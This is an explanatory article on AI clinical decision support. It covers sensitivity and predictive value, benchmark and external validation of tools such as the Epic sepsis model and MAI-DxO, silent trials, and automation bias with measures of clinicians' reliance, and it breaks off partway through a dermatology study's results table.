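# AI decision support at the bedside: the evidence needed before clinicians rely on it, and the effect of automation bias

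## What is AI clinical decision support, and how did it reach the bedside?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific advice, warnings or information to inform a decision about care. Examples include a pop-up warning about two drugs that interact, a score for a patient's risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), a box around a suspicious spot on a mammogram, and a written answer to a doctor's question about a dose. A textbook is not decision support, because its contents are the same for every patient. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* describes a traditional design in which the software matches a patient's characteristics to a computerised store of medical knowledge and presents an assessment or recommendation, and the clinician decides.

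The idea of AI clinical decision support is about fifty years old. The systems of the 1970s were slow to use, connected poorly with other hospital computer systems and often stayed inside universities. Many current systems run inside the electronic health record, the software clinicians use to read and write patients' notes and order drugs and tests.

Artificial intelligence has widened the range of decisions such software can advise on. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies and found that AI tools only sometimes improved clinicians' decisions. Part of the difficulty is that a clinician using an accurate tool may not make equally accurate decisions. People are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice, or the absence of a warning, without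 checking it against other information. A tool that is usually right can therefore lead a clinician into an error they would have avoided without it.

### How the advice arrives

Alerts appear unprompted. *The Impact of eHealth on the Quality and Safety of Health Care* distinguishes active alerts, which the user has to act on, from passive ones, which pop up but require no action.

Decision support software can give a second reading of a scan, a slide or live video from a camera inside the body. It marks regions that look abnormal or gives the whole image a score. A mark that appears before the clinician has looked at the image can influence where they look.

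A chat tool answers only when a clinician asks it a question. Unless it also has access to the patient's record, it receives only the information the clinician chooses to include, and its answer will not account for any detail left out.

A background check runs while the clinician writes notes or enters orders. The software compares the plan with the rest of the record and interrupts only if something looks wrong. Most of the time it doesn't interrupt, which may mean that the plan is sound or that the software missed a problem.

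### Rules, predictive models and language models

The oldest form of decision support uses rules that people write, mostly as if-then statements, as *Biodiagnostics in an era of global pandemics* explains. For example, if a patient takes warfarin (a blood thinner) and the clinician orders clarithromycin (an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect), the system shows a bleeding warning. Early expert systems included Mycin, for bacterial infections in hospital patients, and Internist-1, for internal medicine, according to *Clinical decision support system RHINA in the diagnosis and treatment*. When a rule gives bad advice, a person can find it and correct it. But rules are expensive to produce because experts have to write every one, and in some fields the evidence needed to write them does not exist.

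A predictive model replaces the written rule with a pattern learned from past patients. The US government's definition, which TechTarget's *Hospital adoption of EHR-integrated predictive AI spikes* quotes, covers statistics and machine learning that classify people or give them a risk score. A simple version computes a weighted sum of measurements,

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where each x is something in the record, such as age or pulse, and turns the sum into a probability with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Nobody writes the weights b. A computer adjusts them until the probabilities fit what happened to thousands of earlier patients. The hospital then picks a threshold, say p = 0.2, above which an alert appears. Image-reading software follows the same principle with millions of weights, and with pixels in place of measurements. No line of such a model states a medical reason. The weights can also go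 stale as patients and diseases change, a failure that Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls silent drift.

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is an AI system that is trained on text and answers in prose. It builds an answer piece by piece, computing which word fragment is likely to follow the question and the text so far. Some clinical products first search a library of guidelines or journal articles and add the passages they find to the question. In August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asked for public comment on how to handle generative AI, which includes language models. The FDA warned that devices using generative AI may introduce risks that older software does not. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) highlights two reasons from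 the agency's paper: the devices may accept open-ended inputs, and their outputs vary. A tester can list everything that a drug-interaction rule will do, but not every question that doctors will type into a chat tool. The tool's false answers can also be as fluent as its true ones.

### From the back office to the visit

Much of the AI in health care does office work, such as assigning billing codes, scheduling appointments and turning recorded conversations into visit notes. But in 2024 the most common use of predictive AI in US hospitals was clinical, predicting inpatients' risks, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?*. Its use in billing and scheduling was catching up, rising by 25 and 16 percentage points respectively in a year. These figures only partly fit the usual account that AI started with office work and then moved on to diagnosis and treatment.

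The shift is easier to see among individual doctors, whom the American Medical Association (AMA) has surveyed about AI since 2023. In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of physicians used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. Over the same two years, the share who used it to summarise medical research and standards of care tripled from 13% to 39%, making this the most common use. The share who used it for assistive diagnosis rose from 12% to 17%. A doctor who reads a summary of the standard of care between patients is probably about to act on it, even though it is not a diagnosis.

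Errors are harder to catch at the bedside than in billing. A wrong billing code passes a coder, a claims department and an insurer, and any of them can correct it weeks later at the cost of some money. A doctor may act on a wrong dose recommendation within minutes, and the pharmacist who fills the order sees only the order, so often one person is the only check between the advice and the act. Sánchez adds that older instruments such as laboratory analysers supply a number for the clinician to interpret, whereas AI tools supply the interpretation, which enters the clinician's deliberation directly. A colleague who reviews the case later may find a reasonable-looking decision and no sign of which part the software contributed.

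### One consultation, step by step

A hypothetical 68-year-old man who takes warfarin comes to a small clinic with a cough and a fever. His wife mentions from across the room that he has been confused since the morning. Few clinics would have all the tools described below, but together they show where AI decision support can help or cause harm.

Before the doctor sits down, software has condensed twenty years of the patient's records into a paragraph. The doctor can learn about an old kidney problem in seconds, but the summary is misleading if it omits the patient's warfarin, because the doctor can't tell from the summary what is missing. During the conversation, another program drafts the visit note from a recording. The microphone doesn't pick up the wife's remark about confusion, so the draft omits it, which at this stage is only a clerical error.

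The doctor orders a chest X-ray. No radiologist is in the building, and the image software marks a faint shadow at the base of the right lung, which the doctor might well have overlooked. The shadow looks like pneumonia. The software does not mark a small nodule higher up on the left, and the doctor, who now has an explanation for the fever, stops looking. This is an omission error, a failure to act because the system gave no warning.

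Next the doctor asks a chat tool which antibiotics suit pneumonia in a man of 68 who can go home. The answer includes clarithromycin, which is reasonable for the question as typed, but the doctor didn't mention that the patient takes warfarin. A doctor who relied on the answer and prescribed clarithromycin would make a commission error, which means following wrong automated advice. When the doctor orders the drug, an if-then rule of the kind described above displays a bleeding warning. This rule is the oldest technology in the example, and it prevents the error only if the doctor reads the warning instead of dismissing it like the dozen before it.

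The background check of the notes runs last. New confusion and an age of 65 or more both count towards hospital admission in a common severity score for pneumonia, so the check should flag the plan to send him home. But it works from the draft note, which omits the confusion, so no warning appears. An omission by a note-taking program, usually classed as back-office software, has led to a clinical error.

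### How many clinicians and hospitals use these tools

The fullest counts come from the United States, and all are self-reported. In the AMA survey, which ran in January and February 2026, 72% of physicians said they used at least one AI tool in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The headline figure in AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* is higher, at 81%, because it adds the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offers. Even the 72% overstates the use of decision support, because it includes doctors who use AI only for translation or for letters to patients.

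ASTP (2025), a brief from the federal health department's technology office, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, the latest year with federal figures, up from 66% in 2023. Use was 86% among hospitals that belonged to a larger system and 37% among independent ones. It also varied by supplier of record software, from 90% among customers of the market leader to, according to Becker's Hospital Review, 50% among the rest. Many hospitals seem to have got predictive AI as part of a record system they already had. Generative AI was less common. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports a survey of 2,174 hospitals in which 31.5% had a generative AI tool inside the record in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to have one within a year.

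The FDA last updated its public list of AI-enabled medical devices on 4 September 2026, according to *CDRH New* (2026), the news log of its device centre. *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, counts 1,614 entries in that version, including 42 from the two decades to 2015 and 335 from 2025. Smaller totals published earlier in 2026, such as the roughly 1,450 in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), probably reflect older versions of the list.

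The list covers devices that companies may sell and does not show how many clinicians use them. The FDA cautions that it is incomplete. Radiology accounted for 76% of the devices authorised by the end of 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. The Congressional Research Service noted that, as of June 2026, the agency did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI. The list is therefore mostly imaging software, and we can learn very little from it about the research summaries that 39% of American doctors now use.

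### The measures used to judge a tool

An imaginary ward is enough to explain most of the statistics in this field. Of its 1,000 patients, 50 deteriorate, and a warning tool produces these results:

| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the problem whom the tool flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the problem whom it leaves alone, 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, 40 of 135, or about 30%. A nurse who answers these alerts finds a false alarm seven times in ten, which may surprise anyone who had read only the first two figures. The reason is that positive predictive value depends on how common the problem is:

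PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

On a quieter ward, where 10 patients in 1,000 deteriorate, the same tool gives 8 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so its positive predictive value falls to 7.5%.

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match what happens. If a tool gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk of deteriorating, about 20 of them should deteriorate. If only 5 do, the tool overstates the risk fourfold, even if it ranks patients in the right order.

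An odds ratio is the odds of a result in one group divided by the odds in another. The odds are the number of people who have the result divided by the number who do not. Suppose 40 of 100 doctors reach the right diagnosis with a tool and 25 of 100 without it. The odds are 40/60 with the tool and 25/75 without it, so the odds ratio is 2. But only 1.6 times as many doctors were right, so an odds ratio of 2 does not mean that twice as many were right.

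A confidence interval gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening that Sánchez reviews, radiologists with AI support found 1.29 times as many cancers as those without it, with a 95% interval of 1.09 to 1.51. The whole interval lies above 1, the ratio that would mean no difference. An earlier analysis, after about 80,000 women, gave an interval of 1.0 to 1.5, so no difference was still just possible.

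In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the tool. If doctors chose for themselves, the most enthusiastic might use it first, and their patients might do better for reasons unrelated to the software. The MASAI researchers assigned nearly 106,000 women at random, which makes such differences between the groups unlikely.

A process outcome measures what clinicians did or wrote, and a patient outcome measures what happened to patients. In a colonoscopy trial that Sánchez also covers, doctors with detection software found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it. This detection rate is a process outcome. The trial did not measure bowel cancers or deaths, which are patient outcomes. Most authorised tools lack evidence on patient outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched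 a trial registry and the medical literature for every AI device that the FDA had cleared by early December 2025, and found three with an evaluation of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The search could have missed studies that do not name the device, but it would have had to miss a great many for most devices to have such evidence.

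## What can be learned by testing the tool without clinicians?

Before clinicians rely on a tool, its developers or a hospital can run it on cases whose answers they already know or will soon learn. They can start with benchmark cases, then move to records from hospitals that had no part in building the tool, then to records from the hospital that wants to use it, and finally to current patients, with the output hidden from staff. The later tests are closer to ward conditions and expose faults that the earlier ones can't. But no clinician reads the advice and decides what to do in any of these tests, so even a perfect score doesn't show whether the tool would improve care.

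### Benchmark cases

A benchmark is a fixed set of cases with agreed answers. It is inexpensive to run and makes tools easy to compare, because they all answer the same cases. Many medical benchmarks consist of exam questions, which have become too easy for us to learn much from the scores. For example, some language models score about 99% on MedQA, a widely used set.

A high score can also result from data leakage, in which information about the answers gets into a model's development or its inputs. If a language model's training text included the exam questions and their answers, its score partly measures recall. In a predictive model, leakage can come from an input that reveals the answer, such as an antibiotic order in a model meant to predict infection.

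Researchers at Microsoft built a benchmark that is closer to a doctor's work. Their system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), uses a language model to simulate a panel of physicians who propose diagnoses and choose tests. It starts with a short description of the patient and must request every other finding from a second AI program, the gatekeeper, which holds the case record. The results appeared in *Science* in October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians. On 325 emergency department visits that led to admission, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, describes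 the system as more than twice as accurate as the physicians, which is true of the journal cases, but on the emergency visits it was 1.7 times as accurate.

The physicians could consult reference materials, an improvement on the version of the study that Microsoft released in 2025. In that version, 21 experienced physicians averaged 20% on the journal cases and MAI-DxO scored 85.5%, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Pushes Toward ‘Medical Superintelligence’ in Healthcare*. Those physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or digital tools, according to Maginative's *Microsoft's MAI-DxO Crushes Doctors at Medical Diagnosis while Cutting Costs*. The physicians' score is much higher under the more realistic rules, although other details of the study may have changed too. A generalist baffled by a case would normally also call a specialist.

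Leakage may explain part of the gap on the journal cases, since the journal published them with their answers, but probably not all of it. The gap was still 33 points on the emergency records, which are less likely to be in a model's training text because researchers have to apply for access to them.

Even a real gap in diagnostic accuracy would not show that patients get better care. The journal's cases are unusually hard, and all end in a firm diagnosis. Clinicians also see people with nothing much wrong, and a benchmark without such patients can't measure how often a tool would order tests for a rare disease in someone with a cold. The gatekeeper gives clear answers from a record that clinicians had already compiled, whereas real patients forget symptoms or mention them late. No physician acted on MAI-DxO's advice, so no patient's treatment changed.

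A separate study in *Science*, by researchers at Harvard Medical School and a Boston hospital, compared an OpenAI model with physicians on emergency patients' records. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model's diagnoses were correct or nearly correct 67% of the time and the physicians' 55%, a much smaller gap than Microsoft reported. The model received only text. In KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026), Adam Rodman, a co-author of the study, says the model would probably have done worse with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

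### Accuracy and unnecessary care

A tool that orders every possible test will miss few diseases, so a benchmark that counts only correct diagnoses can favour excessive testing. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* describes a 2026 study in *NEJM AI* that compared the cost of care plans from language models and physicians. The researchers gave 20 general-purpose models 200 anonymised notes from outpatient and emergency visits and asked for a care plan for each. They priced the plans at the 2026 rates of Medicare, the US public insurer for older people. The models' plans averaged $314 a visit, compared with $97 for the physicians' own plans. Averages for individual models ranged from $209 to $599.

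According to Hi-News.ru's *Нейросети советуют больше анализов, чем врачи. В чём подвох?*, extra tests made up about $105 of the difference and extra specialist referrals about $111, and the totals exclude drug prices. Physicians had ordered no tests in two-thirds of the visits. The AI plans added tests, often routine blood panels, in 45% to 79% of those visits, depending on the model. When the researchers instructed the models to be frugal, the plans from the strictest prompt still cost 1.4 times as much as the physicians' plans.

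A diagnosis score would not measure any of this, because a model could name the right disease in every case and still recommend unnecessary blood tests and referrals for most patients. Unnecessary tests can also do harm. Dean Ariel, a doctor who worked on another study of such advice, gives the example of an unneeded MRI scan that finds a harmless bulge in a spinal disc and leads to worry and treatment.

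However, a difference from the physician's plan was not necessarily a mistake. The physicians had seen the patients and the models had only the notes, so some of the extra tests may have been a reasonable response to missing information. Nearly a fifth of the AI plans included guideline-supported care that the physician had omitted. The study therefore measures how much the models' advice differs from what doctors do, which is only partly due to wasteful care.

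The tests MAI-DxO chose cost only a third to a half as much as the physicians' choices, which seems to conflict with the *NEJM AI* study. But its designers built it to weigh the price of each test, and they compared it with physicians who were struggling with very hard cases, whereas in most of the *NEJM AI* visits the physician saw no reason to test.

In Ariel's own study, published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, AI models recommended much less unneeded care. His team at the Israeli health organisation Clalit and Ben-Gurion University wrote 225 scenarios from 15 recommendations of Choosing Wisely, a campaign against unneeded procedures. They matched each patient who did not need a test or treatment with a similar patient who did. Six models answered every scenario three times, giving 4,050 answers, as *ИИ-модели проверили на медицинских рекомендациях* (2026) reports. The Jewish Chronicle's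 *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* reports that the models advised against unneeded care in 94.6% of cases and wrongly advised against needed care in 0.6%. They did worse where doctors disagree, recommending an unneeded thyroid ultrasound in 42.8% of responses about small nodules found by chance. On the same disputed cases, one model recommended unneeded tests less than 10% of the time and another 80%.

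The results probably differ from the cost study's because the questions were different. Each scenario involved a decision about one test or treatment, whereas a request for a whole care plan gives a model many chances to add something. Doctors ask chat tools both kinds of question, so neither result is the true rate of over-testing.

Recommending too little care can be worse than recommending too much. Researchers at Stanford and Harvard built a benchmark called NOHARM, which scores both kinds of error, from 100 real requests for specialist advice. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or sending the patient to hospital, by how much each would help or harm. ZDNet Korea's *AI 의사 못 믿겠네…심각한 오류 4건 중 3건이 '진단 누락'* reports that the worst of 31 AI tools gave advice that could cause severe harm in about 22 of 100 cases, and the best in about 9. More than three-quarters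 of the severe errors were failures to recommend something the patient needed. A dummy tool that always recommended doing nothing was more dangerous than every real tool.

The NOHARM study also checked whether other test scores predicted safety. A model's MedQA score correlated moderately (0.51, where 1 is a perfect correlation) with how well it avoided doubtful treatments, but not with how safe its advice was overall. No exam or general AI benchmark predicted whether a model would recommend everything the patient needed. A hospital that chooses a chat tool by its exam score is therefore selecting mostly for something other than safety.

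### Patients from other hospitals

External validation means testing a model on patients from places or periods not used to build it. A model can learn one hospital's habits that have nothing to do with disease, such as which ward orders a certain blood test, which makes it less accurate elsewhere. The best-known example is a sepsis warning from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it before outside researchers had published a thorough test.

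In Epic's own studies, the model had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random scores would give 0.5. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 of their hospital's admissions from 2018 and 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63.

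The study's counts can be used to check the other figures. Sepsis developed in 2,552 admissions, and the model missed 1,709 of these, so it caught 843, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised alerts in 6,971 admissions, and 843 of these involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. The other 6,128 were among the 35,903 admissions without sepsis, which gives a specificity of 83%. Habib (2021), an editorial published with the study, gives the same three percentages.

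For 1,000 patients, of whom 70 have sepsis, the arithmetic is:

true alerts = 0.33 × 70 ≈ 23

false alerts = 0.17 × 930 ≈ 158

share of alerts that are correct = 23 / (23 + 158) ≈ 13%

The published share of patients with alerts who had sepsis is 12% because slightly fewer than 70 in 1,000 patients overall had sepsis. Staff would have checked about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis, and 47 of the roughly 70 patients with sepsis would have had no alert.

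Many of the correct alerts were also of little use. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. The alerts might therefore have sped up treatment for about one patient per 38 alerts.

University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Singh blamed the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's on how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic counted a patient as a case if the hospital had billed for sepsis, and billing habits differ between hospitals. It also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore trained to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, and doctors sometimes miss it. Antibiotic orders were also among its inputs, which is the second kind of leakage described above. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics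 already suspects an infection, so a warning that depends on the order gives the doctor little new information.

Later studies mostly agreed with Michigan's, but the model's accuracy varied a great deal between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with more than 900,000 patients or admissions and found an AUROC of 0.65. Chance explained almost none of the variation between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUROCs in earlier validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83, as good as Epic had reported. A hospital therefore can't tell from the average how well the model would work on its own wards.

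### The hospital's own patients

Local validation repeats the test on patients at the hospital that wants to use the tool. Epic's second version, released in 2022, partly includes this step, because each hospital can adjust the model to its own past patients. It also uses a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems that had switched to this version. To compare the sites, they chose an alert threshold for each one that would catch 60% of its sepsis cases.

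| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before clinicians acted | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

The new version was better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's flags were correct only 7% to 14% of the time. Its accuracy still matters because more than 100 health organisations were using it in August 2025.

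The table also shows why a hospital can't rely on another hospital's results. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and nobody would have known without a local test. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its flags were correct than at Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. The median warning time was seven hours at Michigan and less than an hour and a half at Emory.

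A local test can also reveal poor calibration. The first version was poorly calibrated at Michigan, so a doctor who read its score as a percentage risk would have treated too many patients or too few.

The proportion of flags that are correct depends heavily on how the analysis counts them. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When each visit was counted once, 13% to 26% of flags were correct. When each score was counted separately, and a flag was correct only if sepsis followed within four hours, the figure was 2% to 4%. The per-visit figure suits a hospital that wants a daily watchlist of patients, while the per-score figure is closer to what a nurse needs to know when an alert appears.

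Wong and colleagues also had to leave out patients who met the definition of sepsis within their first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using the scores at that point. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model's sensitivity there falls from 60% to about 42%. The definition also requires a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it excludes patients whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated. The study therefore can't show whether the model would have caught these patients, who most needed it.

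Subgroups need a separate check, because a good average can hide poor results in a small group. Wong and colleagues compared accuracy by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences beyond those that followed from how common sepsis was in each group. But such a check can miss problems in small groups. Only 32 Asian patients at Michigan had sepsis. If the model's true sensitivity for them were 60%, the measured figure could fall anywhere between about 43% and 77% by chance, so one hospital's data could easily miss a serious weakness. Pooling data from several hospitals makes the groups larger but can hide local differences, and hospitals' patient populations can differ widely. Black patients accounted for 66% of visits at Emory and 5% in Oregon.

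### Silent trials

All the tests on stored records share a weakness because those records are complete, whereas a live record fills up over hours. A blood test taken at eight o'clock may appear in the record under that time even though the result arrived at ten. A model tested on that record could use the result in a prediction made at nine, which would be impossible on the ward. The editorial *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice* argues that retrospective validation can't show whether the data a model requires are available when clinicians need the prediction.

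A silent trial, also called shadow testing, runs the tool on live patient data but hides the output from the treating clinicians. The developers freeze the model beforehand so that nobody can adjust it to the results. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* lists what such a trial measures: whether the data arrive, how much is missing, how quickly the tool responds, how often it would raise an alert, and whether its accuracy drifts over time. A hospital can therefore find out before clinicians start using a tool that it would, for example, send 90 alerts a night to a ward with two nurses.

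*Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* (2026) describes such a trial of HemaGuide, an AI agent that recommends treatment for blood cancers. For one month, HemaGuide processed the documents of consecutive patients the day before the hospital's tumour board, a meeting of specialists, was due to discuss their cases. The board then decided without seeing HemaGuide's recommendations. Of 92 cases, 64 met the criteria for analysis, and the recommendations agreed with the board's decisions in 53 of those (82.8%). Agreement was similar for lymphomas (31 of 38) and leukaemias (8 of 9).

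The design rules out the possibility that the board agreed with the software because it had followed it. It also rules out leakage of the answer, because HemaGuide gave its recommendation before the board had decided. But with only 64 cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly lie anywhere between about 72% and 90%. The trial also left out almost a third of the cases, which a tool in use would still need to either answer or decline. Agreement with the board also doesn't prove that a recommendation was right. In the 11 cases where they disagreed, either could have been wrong, and only the patients' later course could help to settle which.

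Silent trials give clearer results when the tool predicts an outcome that staff will record anyway. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial of a model that predicts length of stay at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. The model ran on 1,052 heart-related admissions in the first half of 2024. It made each prediction at admission, where clinicians could not see it, and the researchers compared the prediction with the actual stay. They analysed the results month by month, which can reveal a decline in performance that a six-month average would hide.

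Hiding the tool's alerts from staff also keeps them from affecting the outcomes used to judge its accuracy. Once staff can see a sepsis alert, they may order the cultures and antibiotics that cause a patient to be recorded as a sepsis case, which makes the tool look more accurate than it is. Or they may treat an infection so early that sepsis never develops, and a useful alert then counts as a false one. Hospitals that monitor a tool after launch have to deal with both effects.

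Hospitals should therefore run a silent trial before launch, but they often miss that chance. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions of the Epic model silently, but the four health systems already depended on sepsis alerts and could not switch them off. Hiding the output also raises an ethical problem. *Transforming sepsis management* discusses how the software may flag a patient who is getting worse while the people at the bedside don't know. Researchers can defend this while they have no good evidence that the warnings help. It becomes harder to defend with each correct warning that nobody sees, though a correct warning still doesn't show that a nurse who saw it would have acted on it.

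## What is automation bias, and how is it measured?

Clinicians who see a tool's advice may accept wrong advice without checking it, which is automation bias, or they may reject or ignore correct advice, which is under-reliance. Encouraging staff to trust a tool more could reduce under-reliance but worsen automation bias, so a study that measures only one of them can mislead.

### From the cockpit to the clinic

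According to Sánchez, researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) first described automation bias in aviation. Suppose a cockpit has a warning light for engine fires, and the pilot can also check the engine's temperature. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine because of the light alone makes a commission error. A pilot who overlooks a rising temperature during a real fire because the light is off makes an omission error. In both cases, the pilot didn't use available evidence that the automated system was wrong. If the pilot had no way of knowing that the light was wrong, the error wouldn't count as automation bias.

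Clinicians can make both kinds of error, as in the consultation described earlier. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) reports that automation bias may be strongest when the system labels a case normal. This is worrying because a clinician who believes a scan is normal has little reason to look at it again.

### Bias as a problem of attention

Researchers used to treat automation bias separately from complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and argued that they overlap, because both depend on where people direct their attention. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and the manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention. Neglecting a system that seldom fails is fairly sensible when someone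 has too much to do. Complacency affected both experts and beginners, and practice alone did not eliminate it.

This account predicts when clinicians will be most at risk. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several things at once and when they are at the end of a shift. All three conditions apply, for example, to a nurse who is finishing a night shift with six patients and an alarm that has been accurate all week.

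Diagnosis fits the account less well, because a radiologist who reads one scan at a time has no competing task. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, nevertheless found automation bias in single tasks like this, typically where the advice was hard to check. A clinician may be able to check a drug dose with one look at a reference table, but checking whether a faint shadow is a tumour means interpreting the image again, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. Lyell and Coiera concluded that the bias is associated with the mental effort a decision demands, whether or not the person is multitasking. Attention can still explain the bias, since one difficult task can use up as much of it as several easy ones.

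How much harm the bias does in medicine is less clear. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 studies from health care and other fields. Most of the research showed that clinical decision support improved performance overall, but people often failed to recognise the new errors it introduced. Its pooled analysis of four health care studies found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no decision support. If 20 in 100 unaided clinicians would get a case wrong, about 25 in 100 would get it wrong after seeing wrong advice.

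Four studies is a small number, and the evidence in the wider literature is not much stronger. Lyell and Coiera found that studies reported the bias in very different ways, and that few tested whether it was statistically significant against a control group. All three reviews also predate ChatGPT. The fluency of language models may make automation bias more common, but Sánchez found no study that tested this directly.

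### Why agreement with the tool is a poor measure

Two clinicians can agree with the tool equally often and still differ greatly in how safely they use it, so counting agreements, the obvious way to measure reliance, is not enough to show whether clinicians use the tool safely.

Suppose a tool is right in 90 of 100 cases. Dr A accepts the 90 correct answers and rejects the 10 wrong ones, so she agrees with the tool 90% of the time and gets every case right. Dr B accepts 80 of the correct answers and all 10 wrong ones, so he also agrees with the tool 90% of the time but gets only 80 cases right. Agreement also includes cases in which the clinician would have given the same answer without the tool, which provide no evidence about reliance.

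The informative cases are the ones in which the clinician and the tool start out with different answers and one of them is right. They give two measures:

- Adoption of correct advice: of the cases where the clinician was wrong and the tool right, the share in which the clinician switched to the tool's answer.
- Resistance to wrong advice: of the cases where the clinician was right and the tool wrong, the share in which the clinician kept the right answer.

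Max Schemmer and others proposed these measures in 2023 as relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Ideally both would be 100%. A clinician who always copies the tool scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and a clinician who ignores it scores the reverse, so neither score means much alone.

Together they determine how much a tool changes accuracy:

change in accuracy = a × adoption − b × (1 − resistance)

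Here a is the share of all cases in which the clinician is wrong and the tool is right, and b is the share in which the clinician is right and the tool is wrong. The first term counts the errors the tool helps to correct, and the second counts the right answers clinicians give up because of it. The formula assumes that nothing changes when both start out right or both wrong.

These measures require knowing what each clinician thought before seeing the advice, so researchers usually ask for an answer, show the advice and ask again. This works for a diagnosis but less well for a missing alert, because there is no natural moment to ask when the tool shows nothing. Omission errors are often easier to measure by comparing clinicians who have the tool with others who don't. Asking for an answer first may also make clinicians more careful than they would be on a ward, where the advice is often on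 the screen before they have formed an opinion.

### The formula applied to a real study

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA on 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. CORA is a tool that uses a language model to search guidelines and a textbook, searches again if the results are insufficient, and then answers with links to the passages it used. This was a vignette study, in which clinicians decide on written cases rather than on patients in their care. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, they chose an answer alone, saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and then kept or changed their original answer.

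Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, 8 stayed the same and 1 got worse. Before the physicians had seen any advice, the decisions divided like this:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician right | 473 | 48 | 521 |
| Physician wrong | 171 | 44 | 215 |
| Total | 644 | 92 | 736 |

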